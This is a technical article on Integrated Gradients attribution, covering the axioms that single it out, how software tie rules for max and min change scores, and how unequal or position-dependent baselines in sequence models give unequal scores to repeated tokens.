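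One might try to save the claim by strengthening the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a version that also applies to unequal values. If $F$ is symmetric in $i$ and $j$, then exchanging their values in both the input and the baseline must exchange their attributions:

$$A_i(x, x') = A_j(x^*, x'^*)$$

The identity in step 2 of the proof shows that IG satisfies this. Unfortunately, the curved path just described also satisfies it, because each exponent depends only on its own coordinate's displacement.

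Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's counterexample to the stronger version is a method that follows the straight line almost everywhere. From (1, 0) to (2, 1) it moves $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, and from (0, 1) to (1, 2) it moves $x_2$ first and then $x_1$. For the product, the first route gives shares of 0 and 2, where IG gives 0.5 and 1.5. The second route gives 2 and 0, as the stronger axiom requires. So a method can satisfy the stronger axiom and still give different shares from IG for particular inputs.

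### Axioms that do single it out

The symmetry axiom does not link pairs of variables with equal endpoints to pairs without them, but affine scale invariance does. An attribution method has this property if changing the units of any one input, which replaces $x_i$ with $c x_i + d$ where $c \neq 0$, leaves all attributions unchanged, provided that the model is adjusted to accept the new units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the property with a temperature example, in which a model that reads degrees Fahrenheit and one that first converts from Celsius should produce the same explanation.

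The curved path fails this test. If $x_2$ is a length in metres, a user could record it in half-metres as $y_2 = 2x_2$. The input (1, 0.5) becomes (1, 1) and the model becomes $x_1 y_2 / 2$. Both displacements are now 1, so the path is straight and the shares change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 and 0.25.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that is both symmetry-preserving and affine scale invariant. If every input value differs from its baseline value, changing each variable's units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. Every variable then has the same endpoints, so symmetry requires the path to be the diagonal, which becomes the straight line from baseline to input in the original units. A variable whose input value equals its baseline value stays constant along any monotone path, so it gets zero attribution from every monotone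 path method, including IG.

Neither property is enough alone. A method that always follows the curve $(t, t^2)$, scaled to fit the endpoints, is affine scale invariant but gives unequal shares to symmetric variables. The theorem also does not cover methods that average over several paths. The baseline Shapley value, which averages over $n!$ paths, satisfies both properties but differs from IG. It is affine scale invariant because it depends only on the model's outputs at mixtures of baseline and input values, and a change of units does not change those outputs.

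A different characterization, which builds on work by the economist Peyton Young from 1985, rules out the baseline Shapley value without assuming a path. It rests on the attribution per unit of displacement, $A_i / (x_i - x_i')$. Symmetric monotonicity requires that, for two models $F$ and $G$ and two inputs $i$ and $j$ that both differ from their baseline values,

$$\text{if } \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \le \frac{\partial G}{\partial x_j} \text{ everywhere between baseline and input, then } \frac{A_i(F)}{x_i - x_i'} \le \frac{A_j(G)}{x_j - x_j'}$$

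Here "between" means anywhere in the box with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. An input that equals its baseline value must get zero attribution. IG meets the requirement because its attribution per unit is the average derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and smaller derivatives have a smaller average.

In the earlier example $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), the two partial derivatives are equal everywhere, so IG must give both variables the same attribution per unit of change from the baseline. Its attributions of 180 and 36 both work out to 36 per unit, whereas the baseline Shapley values of 170 and 46 work out to 34 and 46 per unit.

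IG is the only method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity for analytic functions, which are functions that equal a power series near every point. To see how the axioms determine the attributions, take $F = x_1 x_2$ and $G = x_2^2 / 2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ and the derivative of $G$ with respect to $x_2$ are both $x_2$. Since $G$ depends only on $x_2$, by dummy and completeness $x_2$ receives the whole change in $G$, which is 1/2. By symmetric monotonicity, $x_1$ receives the same amount in $F$, and by completeness $x_2$ receives the remaining 1/2. A similar two-step argument yields the 2/3 and 1/3 that IG gave for $x_1^2 x_2$.

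Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the result to networks with ReLU and max units, in every case where IG is defined. One way they do this is by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions if the output never falls on any monotone path from the baseline to the input.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterize IG in two other ways. One replaces symmetry with proportionality, which requires each attribution to be proportional to the input's value when the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero. They concede that this looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. The other starts from products of powers of the displacements from the baseline and divides credit in proportion to the exponents. For $(x_1 - x_1')^{100}(x_2 - x_2')$, IG gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the total, whereas the baseline Shapley value gives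 each variable half, a division they find naive.

Because so many derivations lead to the same formula, IG looks less arbitrary than it did when the uniqueness claim failed. Still, each derivation assumes something that a user could reject, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

### Ties in max and min

The proof of symmetry assumed that the partial derivatives exist on the line. The 2017 paper required only that the function be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas show that this is too weak to guarantee even completeness. Their example is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere and so integrates to 0, yet the function rises from 0 to 1. They instead require the function to be Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the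 distance moved, and differentiable at almost every point of the path.

Most kinks in a network don't affect IG. For example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the kink of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at one point, and one point does not affect an integral. The maximum and minimum of two inputs are exceptions. Their kink is the line $x_1 = x_2$, which has no area, so both functions are differentiable almost everywhere in the plane. But when the inputs are equal and their baselines are equal, IG's whole path lies on that line, as in the earlier example of the maximum. IG therefore has no derivative to integrate under the same conditions in which the axiom requires equal scores.

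Software returns a gradient even at a tie, where the maximum is not differentiable. Automatic differentiation combines a stored derivative rule for each elementary operation, and the rule for the maximum must specify what to return at a tie. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, compares two implementations of the maximum of four numbers at the point (1, 1, 1, 1). One returns the gradient (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other returns (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Both are valid generalized derivatives, as is any other set of four non-negative weights that add up to 1.

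PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, uses both rules. According to the documentation for *torch.max*, the function divides the gradient evenly between tied values when it takes the maximum over a whole array. When it takes the maximum along one axis, the gradient goes only to the element whose index it returns, which is the first of the tied values. *torch.amax* always divides the gradient evenly, and the same rules apply to the minimum. According to *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, Python's built-in `max` sends the gradient to the first tied value.

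Where a convex function is not differentiable, PyTorch's general rule is to use the subgradient of smallest norm, the shortest of the valid gradient vectors. For a tied maximum, this vector divides the gradient evenly among the tied inputs, so `torch.max` along an axis departs from the rule. For a ReLU at zero, the shortest choice is 0. As a result, if $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, the whole gradient goes to $x_2$ at a tie.

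With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the usual IG sum therefore gives different scores for the same function, depending on the code:

| Code for the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.max(x)` | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `torch.amax(x, dim=0)` | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `torch.max(x, dim=0)` | 1 | 0 |
| `max(x)` in plain Python | 1 | 0 |
| `relu(x1 - x2) + x2` | 0 | 1 |

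Every row adds up to 1, so the completeness check that developers rely on can't detect the difference. Changing the number of steps has no effect. IG satisfies implementation invariance wherever it is defined, but the property fails here.

The even division is better justified. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn approximate ReLU networks by replacing each ReLU with the softplus, a smooth curve that can match it as closely as one likes. The slope of the softplus at zero is 1/2 however close the approximation, so IG attributes 0.5 to each variable in the smoothed maximum. The baseline Shapley value, which needs no derivatives, gives the same result. But the even division holds only at the tie. If the input is (1, 1.001), the second variable is larger all along the line, and IG attributes the whole 1.001 to it.

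Ties of this kind can arise in text classifiers that use max-pooling, which calculates a response at every position and keeps only the largest. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG, with an all-zero baseline, to a question classifier based on Yoon Kim's 2014 architecture, which slides filters over the words and max-pools each filter's responses over all positions. Boustany reports that the standard max-pooling operation in automatic differentiation libraries sends the gradient to the first of the tied entries.

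Suppose a model outputs the largest response of a filter that covers one word at a time and is linear in the word's vector. In "good food and good service", the largest response is 0.6, for "good". With an all-zero baseline, the two copies of "good" tie all along the path from the baseline to the input. Standard max-pooling passes the whole gradient to the first copy, so integrated gradients attributes 0.6 to it and 0 to the second, even though the model ignores word order and the baseline is uniform. Dividing the gradient evenly between the copies gives each 0.3. Exact ties are rarer with wider filters, because two copies of a word usually have different neighbours and so produce different responses, but a repeated phrase can still cause a tie.

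These tie rules come from software built for training, where the choice seems to matter less. Boustany found comparable test accuracy for the rules that keep the gradient vector short, while rules that lengthen it could make training unstable. In an attribution, the gradient determines the score directly, so a developer who sees unequal scores in a model with max-pooling should check how the code handles ties before blaming the baseline. Where the pooling covers the whole sequence, replacing it with `torch.amax` leaves the model's output unchanged and divides the credit evenly. This works only if the tie is exact, because if rounding makes one response larger in its last digit, that position receives the whole gradient.

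## How unequal baselines give unequal scores in a symmetric model

If two inputs to a symmetric model have equal values but unequal baselines, they can differ in both their displacements from baseline and their average gradients. Both differences contribute to the gap between their IG scores.

### The displacement term and the path term

Let $i$ and $j$ be symmetric variables with the same input value $x$ and baseline values $b_i$ and $b_j$. Write $G_i$ and $G_j$ for the averages of the two partial derivatives along the line. The IG scores are $A_i = (x - b_i)G_i$ and $A_j = (x - b_j)G_j$. Subtracting them, after adding and subtracting $(x - b_j)G_i$, gives

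$$A_i - A_j = \underbrace{(b_j - b_i)\,G_i}_{\text{displacement term}} + \underbrace{(x - b_j)(G_i - G_j)}_{\text{path term}}$$

The displacement term arises because one variable changes more than the other between the baseline and the input. The path term arises because the line includes points where $x_i \neq x_j$. Symmetry makes the two derivatives equal when $x_i = x_j$, but does not guarantee this at other points. If the baseline values are equal, both terms are zero.

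The table gives the result for five symmetric functions of two variables, all with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0.5). Along the line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ until both equal 1 at the input.

| Function | $G_1$ | $G_2$ | IG score of $x_1$ | IG score of $x_2$ | Displacement term | Path term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
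| $x_1 x_2$ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2) + 2\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the sum, both derivatives are 1 everywhere, so only the displacements matter and $x_1$ gets twice as much as $x_2$. In the product, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is larger than $x_1$ on this line, so the path term widens the gap. The maximum depends only on $x_2$ until the end of the line, so the whole change of 0.5 goes to $x_2$, although $x_1$ has the larger displacement.

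The size of each term depends partly on how the algebra is arranged. If we added and subtracted $(x - b_i)G_j$ instead, the two terms for the product would be 0.25 and 0.25, with the same total of 0.5. The total is the same under either arrangement, and the path term always vanishes when the average gradients are equal.

For a quadratic function, the path term can be calculated from second derivatives. The two coordinates start $b_i - b_j$ apart and close the gap at a steady rate, so on average they are half that distance apart, and

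$$G_i - G_j = \tfrac12 (b_j - b_i)(F_{ij} - F_{ii})$$

$F_{ii}$ is the rate at which the derivative for $i$ changes with $x_i$, and $F_{ij}$ is the rate at which it changes with $x_j$. For the product, these are 0 and 1, which gives the difference of 0.25 in the table. For $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, they are 2 and 0, so the difference is −0.5, the path term counteracts the displacement term, and the scores are 1 and 0.75. For other smooth functions, the formula holds approximately when the baseline values are close together, and a small difference between them produces a small gap in the scores.

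Functions with a kink where $x_1 = x_2$ behave differently. With baseline (0, 0.001), IG still divides the minimum into 1 and 0, and it divides the maximum into 0 and 0.999. A tiny difference in the baseline determines which variable gets the whole attribution. In the max-pooling model where "good" had a response of 0.6 at two positions, suppose the baseline produces a response of 0.01 at the fourth word and 0 everywhere else. The second "good" then has the larger response at every point before the end of the line, so it gets 0.59 and the first "good" gets 0. With an all-zero baseline, the division depended on the software's rule for ties. With this baseline, the responses tie only at the final point, so changing the code from `torch.max` to `torch.amax` would not change the exact integral.

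### Equal scores from an unequal baseline

In the last row of the table, the scores are equal even though the baseline values differ, because the larger displacement of $x_1$ happens to cancel the larger gradient of $x_2$. So equal baseline values, though sufficient for equal scores, are not necessary.

The cancellation depends on the input. If both variables have the value $x$, with $x$ above 0.5, the scores are $x$ and $2x - 1$, which are equal only at $x = 1$. At $x = 0.8$ they are 0.8 and 0.6, and at $x = 2$ they are 2 and 3, so which variable scores higher also depends on $x$. A developer who finds equal scores for a repeated word in one sentence can't conclude that the baseline treats the two positions alike.

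### Why the axiom still holds

None of these results violates the symmetry axiom, which also requires equal baseline values.

Changing the units so that every baseline value becomes zero leaves the scores unequal. Sundararajan and Najmi use this step in their proofs, measuring each input from its own baseline value and adjusting the model to match. The attributions don't change because IG is affine scale invariant. For the product, the new variables are $u_1 = x_1$ and $u_2 = x_2 - 0.5$. The baseline becomes (0, 0), the input becomes (1, 0.5), and the model becomes $u_1(u_2 + 0.5)$. The scores are still 0.75 and 0.25. The axiom doesn't apply in the new units either, because the input values are unequal and the model is no longer symmetric.

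### Other attribution methods

The baseline Shapley value and occlusion also use the baseline, and they also give unequal scores. With the same input and baseline as before:

| Function | Baseline Shapley, $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Occlusion, $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.5 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.5 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 |
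| $\min(x_1, x_2) + 2\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 1.25 and 0.75 | 1 and 0.5 |

The gap between the two scores is the same for both methods in every row. For a symmetric function of two variables, each method gives a gap of

$$F(x, b_2) - F(x, b_1)$$

This is the change in output when one variable stays at its input value and the other variable moves between the two baseline values. For the maximum, the variable that stays at 1 determines the output, so the change is zero and the scores are equal. For the last function in the table, the change is 0.5, although IG gave equal scores. The attribution method can therefore affect whether a particular unequal baseline produces unequal scores.

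The formula has two consequences that don't hold for IG. First, if the output never falls when an input rises, the variable with the lower baseline value never gets the smaller score, whereas IG gave it the smaller score for the maximum. Second, if the function is continuous, the gap is small when the two baseline values are close. For the minimum with baseline (0, 0.001), baseline Shapley gives scores of 0.5005 and 0.4995, whereas IG gives 1 and 0. With more than two variables, the occlusion gap keeps the same form, and all the other inputs stay at their actual values. The baseline Shapley gap is an average of such differences, with various sets of the other inputs at their baseline values.

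For some models the inequality is unavoidable. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider a model that depends on only one of its inputs, so that $F(x) = h(x_i)$. If a method satisfies completeness and dummy, that input must get the whole change, $h(x_i) - h(b_i)$, and the others must get nothing. Adding linearity settles the scores for every sum of such models. In the symmetric model $h(x_1) + h(x_2) + \dots$, two inputs with equal values must therefore have a gap of

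$$A_i - A_j = h(b_j) - h(b_i)$$

The input value cancels, so the gap depends only on the baseline. For $x_1 + x_2$ with baseline (0, 0.5), every method that satisfies the three properties must return 1 and 0.5, so choosing a different path cannot make the scores equal. Feng and colleagues note that IG and baseline Shapley agree on all differentiable additive models, which include polynomial and other nonlinear regressions without interactions.

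That leaves changing the baseline or giving up one of the three properties. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and dummy too restrictive, keep only linearity, and construct attributions without a baseline. In their introductory example, with two inputs between 0 and 1, the score of $x_1$ is the average of $F(x_1, y)$ over all values of $y$, and the score of $x_2$ is the average of $F(y, x_2)$. In a symmetric model, equal inputs always get equal scores. But for $x_1 + x_2$ with input (1, 1), each input gets 1.5, so the scores add up to 3 while the output is 2, and they can no longer be read as shares of the output.

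### Models that add up their tokens

The bag-of-words model makes the effect easiest to see. Let $F = g\big(\sum_t e_t\big)$, where $e_t$ is the vector of the token at position $t$ and $g$ is any differentiable function. Changing a coordinate of one token changes the sum by the same amount as changing that coordinate of any other token. All positions therefore have the same gradient at every point of the line, and they share a single average gradient $G$. The token scores are

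$$A_t = (e_t - b_t) \cdot G$$

The path term vanishes, and two copies of a word at positions $s$ and $t$ differ by exactly

$$A_s - A_t = (b_t - b_s) \cdot G$$

Because of the dot product, the gap between the two scores depends on the direction in which the baseline vectors differ, not just on the distance between them. If they differ only in directions to which the model doesn't respond along the line, the scores are equal even when the vectors are far apart. A small difference in a direction with a large gradient can produce a large gap.

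The scores of 0.5 and 0.1 for the two copies of "good" in "good food and good service" can arise this way. Let $g$ be linear, so that $G$ is constant, and suppose that the vector for "good" contributes 0.5 to the output. If the baseline vector at the first position is zero, the first "good" gets 0.5. If the baseline at the fourth position is the vector of a mildly positive word such as "decent", which contributes 0.4, the second "good" gets the remaining 0.1. The different baselines explain the unequal scores, but they don't settle whether the scores are wrong.

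A repeated word makes the problem visible within a single explanation, but unequal baselines also affect words that appear only once. Reordering the text doesn't change the sum of the vectors, so $G$ stays the same, but the score of a word that moves from position $t$ to position $s$ still changes by $(b_t - b_s) \cdot G$. With the baseline just described, a word that contributes 0.2 would get 0.2 in the first position and −0.2 in the fourth. A reader would see the word as evidence for the prediction in one version of the review and against it in the other, although the model's output is the same for both.

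When $g$ is not linear, the baseline at one position can also affect the scores at other positions. Suppose both copies of a word have the value 1 in Sundararajan and colleagues' two-input logistic model, $F = \mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$. The output for this input is about 0.881.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of first copy | Score of second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
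| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0 | 0.150 |
| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.150 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.731 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | −0.105 | 0.105 |

Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) makes the first copy's baseline equal to its input, so its score falls to 0. The second copy's baseline is still 0, but its score falls from 0.190 to 0.150. The line from baseline to input now starts where the sum is 1 and covers only the flatter part of the sigmoid, so the average gradient shared by both copies is smaller.

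The baselines (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all add up to 1, so they give the same baseline output and the same $G$. The total attribution is therefore 0.150 in all three cases, and only its division between the inputs differs. Each input's share is proportional to its displacement from the baseline. This is the proportionality property, with displacements in place of input values because the baseline isn't zero.

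The baseline (2, 0) gives the two copies scores with opposite signs, because one copy is 1 below its baseline value and the other is 1 above. The baseline values add up to 2, as the input values do, so the output is constant along the line between them and the scores must cancel. A developer who follows the advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero would reject (2, 0), but it would pass the completeness check, since the scores add up correctly in every row.

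### A condition that guarantees consistent scores

A guarantee for more complicated models has to cover rearrangements of many positions at once. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove one for invariant models. Their theorem on gradient-based methods covers explanations of the form

$$e(x) = (x - b) \odot \int_0^1 \varphi(\alpha)\, \nabla F\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

where $b$ is the baseline, $\nabla F$ is the list of all partial derivatives, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\varphi$ sets how much weight each point of the line receives. Equal weight everywhere gives IG. Weight at $m$ evenly spaced points gives the sum that a program calculates, and weight only at the end of the line gives the displacement times the gradient at the input.

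Suppose $F$ is differentiable and doesn't change under a set of permutations $g$ of the input's entries. If every $g$ also leaves the baseline $b$ unchanged ($gb = b$), then the explanation $e$ is equivariant, meaning that $e(gx) = g\,e(x)$.

The proof has three steps. Let $\pi(k)$ be the place from which $g$ takes the value that it puts in place $k$.

1. Raising entry $k$ of $gx$ has the same effect on the output as raising entry $\pi(k)$ of $x$, because the two new inputs are rearrangements of each other. Hence $\nabla F(gx) = g\,\nabla F(x)$. This extends the argument about swapped coordinates in the proof that IG preserves symmetry.

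2. Since $gb = b$, the line to the rearranged input is the rearranged line:
$$b + \alpha(gx - b) = g\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)$$
By step 1, the gradients on the new line are the old gradients in their new places, and so are their weighted averages.

3. The displacements also move, since $gx - b = g(x - b)$. Entry $k$ of the new explanation is therefore the old displacement at $\pi(k)$ times the old average gradient at $\pi(k)$, which is $e_{\pi(k)}(x)$.

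In a model that ignores order, two copies of a word then get equal scores, by the swap argument given earlier.

The assumption $gb = b$ enters in steps 2 and 3, which correspond to the path term and the displacement term. If the baseline is rearranged together with the input, the same steps work for any baseline at all:

$$e(gx;\ gb) = g\,e(x;\ b)$$

This explains why the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) gave the same two scores in reverse order. Swapping the two features leaves the input (1, 1) unchanged, so swapping the baseline values swaps the scores.

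Crabbé and van der Schaar prove a similar theorem for occlusion, which doesn't need $F$ to be differentiable. Let $r_k(x)$ be the input with entry $k$ set to its baseline value. Resetting entry $k$ after the rearrangement gives the same result as resetting entry $\pi(k)$ before it, because an unchanged baseline has the same value at both places. In symbols, $r_k(gx) = g\,r_{\pi(k)}(x)$. The model gives $gx$ and $x$ the same output, and likewise the two inputs with an entry reset, so

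$$e_k(gx) = F(gx) - F\big(r_k(gx)\big) = F(x) - F\big(r_{\pi(k)}(x)\big) = e_{\pi(k)}(x)$$

The argument also holds when several entries are reset at once, so it covers occlusion of whole tokens and the baseline Shapley value, which is computed from the model's outputs with different sets of entries set to their baselines.

### How much the condition demands

Whether a baseline is invariant depends on the model's symmetries. If any two positions are interchangeable, as in a bag-of-words model or a Deep Set, an invariant baseline must be uniform. It must also be uniform if the model is invariant under all circular shifts, since some shift moves each time step to any other. If the only symmetry is a swap of two positions, the baseline must have the same value at those two and can have any values elsewhere. A model of four time steps that is invariant only under a circular shift of two steps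 allows a baseline such as (0, 1, 0, 1). A uniform baseline is invariant in all these cases.

A particular model may still get equal scores with an unsuitable baseline, as the minimum plus twice the maximum did, but such a baseline can't guarantee them for every invariant model. The sum of the inputs, for example, is invariant under every rearrangement, and IG, baseline Shapley and occlusion all give it the scores $x - b$. When a rearrangement $g$ is applied to the input, the scores become $gx - b$, while equivariance requires $gx - gb$. These are equal only if $gb = b$. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore recommend using a baseline that the model's symmetries leave unchanged.

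The restriction to permutations is also necessary. The function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and the baseline (0, 0) are both unchanged by rotations around (0, 0). IG gives the input (1, 0) the scores 1 and 0. Rotating the input by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), for which the IG scores are 0.5 and 0.5. Rotating the original scores would instead give about 0.71 and 0.71, which violates completeness because they sum to about 1.41 and the output changes by only 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar show that the gradient alone rotates with the input, but multiplying it entry by entry with the displacement destroys this property. The restriction matters little for sequence models, since their symmetries usually move whole positions.

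Expected Gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from a distribution, can also give unequal scores. In the earlier example of $x_1 + x_2$ with random baseline values, it gives 0.1 and 0.9, the same scores as the Shapley method. Sarpong and Commey list it as symmetry-preserving, reasoning that averaging preserves the properties of IG. That is true if every baseline drawn has equal values at the two positions, but not in general. Sundararajan and Najmi state the missing condition for averages of baseline Shapley values, that the distribution must be symmetric in the same features as the model.

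The same condition is enough for Expected Gradients. If $b$ and $gb$ are equally likely for every baseline $b$, then averaging $e(gx; b)$ gives the same result as averaging $e(gx; gb)$, which equals $g\,e(x; b)$ for each draw. The individual baselines don't have to be uniform. A program that draws only a few baselines will still usually return unequal scores for identical tokens, and Crabbé and van der Schaar found departures from equivariance in their experiments with random baselines.

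The gradient theorem assumes a straight-line path and a differentiable model. It therefore doesn't cover a maximum with tied inputs, and a uniform baseline may not be enough for symmetry in methods that follow other paths. Sarpong and Commey give two examples that fail symmetry: Guided IG, whose path depends on the sizes of the gradients, and Blur IG, whose path isn't rearranged in the same way when the inputs are.

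Attribution methods that use a network's internal layers need a different symmetry condition. *HiLRP* (2026) explains vision transformers by passing the output score backwards from layer to layer. Its equivariance theorem requires that rearranging the input leaves the output unchanged and rearranges the tokens in a matching way at every layer. For IG, symmetry of the output is enough, because the method depends on the network only through its output.

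Some researchers now use equivariance as a training goal rather than a test of explanations. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) notes that earlier work took the model as fixed, and instead trains an image model so that its attributions move with the image. This training signal would be misleading if it came from IG with a position-dependent baseline. For example, the plain sum is invariant, but its attributions would fail the equivariance test with such a baseline, and they could be corrected without changing the model.

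## Where position-dependent baselines come from in sequence models

When two positions have different baselines, the difference is usually a side effect of another decision, such as leaving a start marker in place, adding position vectors to the embeddings, or comparing a text with an edited copy.

### Tokens that stay in the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues attributed a German translation to the words of an English sentence using a baseline in which every embedding is zero except those of the sentence's start and end markers. Each marker has the same embedding in the input and the baseline, so IG gives it a score of zero whatever its gradient is. Occlusion and the baseline Shapley value also give it zero, because resetting it changes nothing.

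*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* also keeps the boundary markers and padding in the baseline for RoBERTa, a transformer that processes a whole text at once and is often used to build classifiers. The kept tokens score zero, and all the credit goes to the words. But a kept token can still affect the scores of the others. For the product $x_1 x_2$, the baseline (1, 0) gave $x_1$ nothing and $x_2$ everything. Likewise, if a marker and a word matter only in combination, keeping the marker gives the word all the credit.

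Boundary markers cause little trouble for symmetry, since nobody compares a start marker with an ordinary word. Chat templates, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, are more likely to cause trouble. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied whether a picture distorts vision-language models' ratings of how concrete a word is. Their IG baseline keeps the template and special tokens, replaces the user's text with padding (or an end-of-text token if the model has no padding token) and replaces the picture with a black image. Suppose "answer" occurs once in the template and once in the user's text, and each copy adds 0.3 to the output. If padding adds nothing, the user's copy gets 0.3 and the template's copy gets 0 because the baseline keeps it. These scores are sensible for measuring what the user's text contributed, but it would be wrong to conclude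 from them that the template had no effect.

An alternative is to compute scores for every token but leave some out of the results. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of uncertainty in language models answering multiple-choice questions, excludes special tokens, padding and formatting labels from its ranking. The excluded tokens still have scores, which can be large, so the remaining scores no longer add up to the change in output.

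*LIG* measures how much each token contributes to each output vector of a layer. One of its baselines uses the output token's own input vector, which makes that token's contribution to itself zero. *LIG* instead fills in this score by rescaling the token's contribution under a zero baseline. If the zero baseline gives 0.6 to the token itself and 0.4 to the other tokens together, and the own-vector baseline gives the others 0.3, the filled-in score is $0.6 \times 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.45$. The scores then add up to 0.75, although the output changes by only 0.3 from the own-vector baseline.

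### Position embeddings

BERT adds a vector for each token to a vector for its position. Hugging Face's *modeling bert* also adds a segment vector, then normalises the sum. To form a baseline, a developer can replace the whole sum with zeros or replace only the token vector. This choice can determine whether two copies of a word get equal attribution scores.

In this example, a linear model adds the values at its two positions. The same word appears at both positions and has an effect of 1, padding has an effect of 0, and the position vectors have effects of +0.2 at the first position and −0.2 at the second. The input values are therefore 1.2 and 0.8.

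| Baseline | Baseline values | Score of first copy | Score of second copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector in place of the sum | 0 and 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Padding with its own position vector | 0.2 and −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Padding with the first position's vector | 0.2 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Here the position-dependent baseline gives the copies equal scores, but the uniform baselines do not. Any uniform baseline would leave a gap of 0.4 between the scores, because the input values differ by that amount. When the padding has its own position vector, position has the same effect on the input and the baseline, so the effect cancels.

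The symmetry axiom does not favour any of the three, since the input values already differ. To measure what the word alone contributed, a user should give the padding the position vector of the word it replaces. Replacing the whole sum with zeros measures the contribution of the word together with its place in the text. One could also count only the token vectors as inputs and treat the position vectors as part of the model. The padding baseline is then uniform, and the scores are still 1 and 1. Whether a baseline counts as uniform therefore depends on where in the network one measures it.

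If the padding at each position keeps that position's vector, the scores stay equal for any output that is a differentiable function of the sum of the vectors, because all positions then have the same average gradient. BERT's normalisation can break this. Its basic form subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so scaling a vector up doesn't change the result. In a simple example, the word is (1, 0, −1), the padding is (0, 0, 0), the position vectors are (0.2, 0, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0, 0.2), and the model adds up the first coordinates after normalisation.

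- At the first position, the word gives (1.2, 0, −1.2) and the padding gives (0.2, 0, −0.2). Both normalise to about (1.22, 0, −1.22), so the first copy scores 0.
- At the second position, the word gives (0.8, 0, −0.8), which again normalises to (1.22, 0, −1.22). The padding gives (−0.2, 0, 0.2), which normalises to the opposite vector, so the second copy scores about 2.45.

These scores describe the model correctly, since replacing the first copy with padding leaves the output unchanged. The example is extreme because all the vectors lie on one line. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates and rarely do this, so the effect should usually be much smaller.

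### Position ids in common software

Software usually identifies positions by number, and a baseline can change these numbers too. Captum's *Bert SQUAD Interpret*, a tutorial for a PyTorch attribution library, builds separate baselines for the word, segment and position embeddings. The code in Captum's *Bert SQUAD Interpret2* sets every position number in the baseline to 0. Number 0 selects the learned vector for the first position, so the baseline places every token at the start of the text instead of removing its position, as in the last row of the table.

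The tutorial's separate baselines show where the gap comes from. In the linear model, the word embeddings score 1 and 1, and the position embeddings score 0 and −0.4. The second copy looks less important only when these scores are added, giving totals of 1 and 0.6. An alternative, suggested in a code comment, is to permute the positions randomly. With two positions, this either leaves the positions unchanged, giving totals of 1 and 1, or swaps them, giving 1.4 and 0.6.

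These results apply only when a program uses the altered position numbers as a baseline. If it replaces the words but passes the actual position numbers to the model throughout, the padding has its own position vector and the scores are equal.

With RoBERTa, a fixed position can arise by accident. Hugging Face's Transformers library creates position numbers automatically if the user supplies none, according to its *Glossary*. Hugging Face's RoBERTa code derives these numbers from the tokens and gives all padding the same number, so a baseline made of padding tokens can have the same position vector everywhere. The RoBERTa code in vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, also derives position numbers from the tokens and the padding number. If the shared vector has an effect of $c$ in the linear model, the scores are $1.2 - c$ and $0.8 - c$, and the gap is again 0.4.

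The automatic numbering can also change the position of a token that the developer meant to leave unchanged. RoBERTa numbers only the tokens that are not padding, so if the baseline has a start marker, ten padding tokens and an end marker, the end marker moves from twelfth place to second. This changes its position vector, so its displacement in the summed embeddings is no longer zero. Supplying the original position numbers for the input and the baseline prevents both problems.

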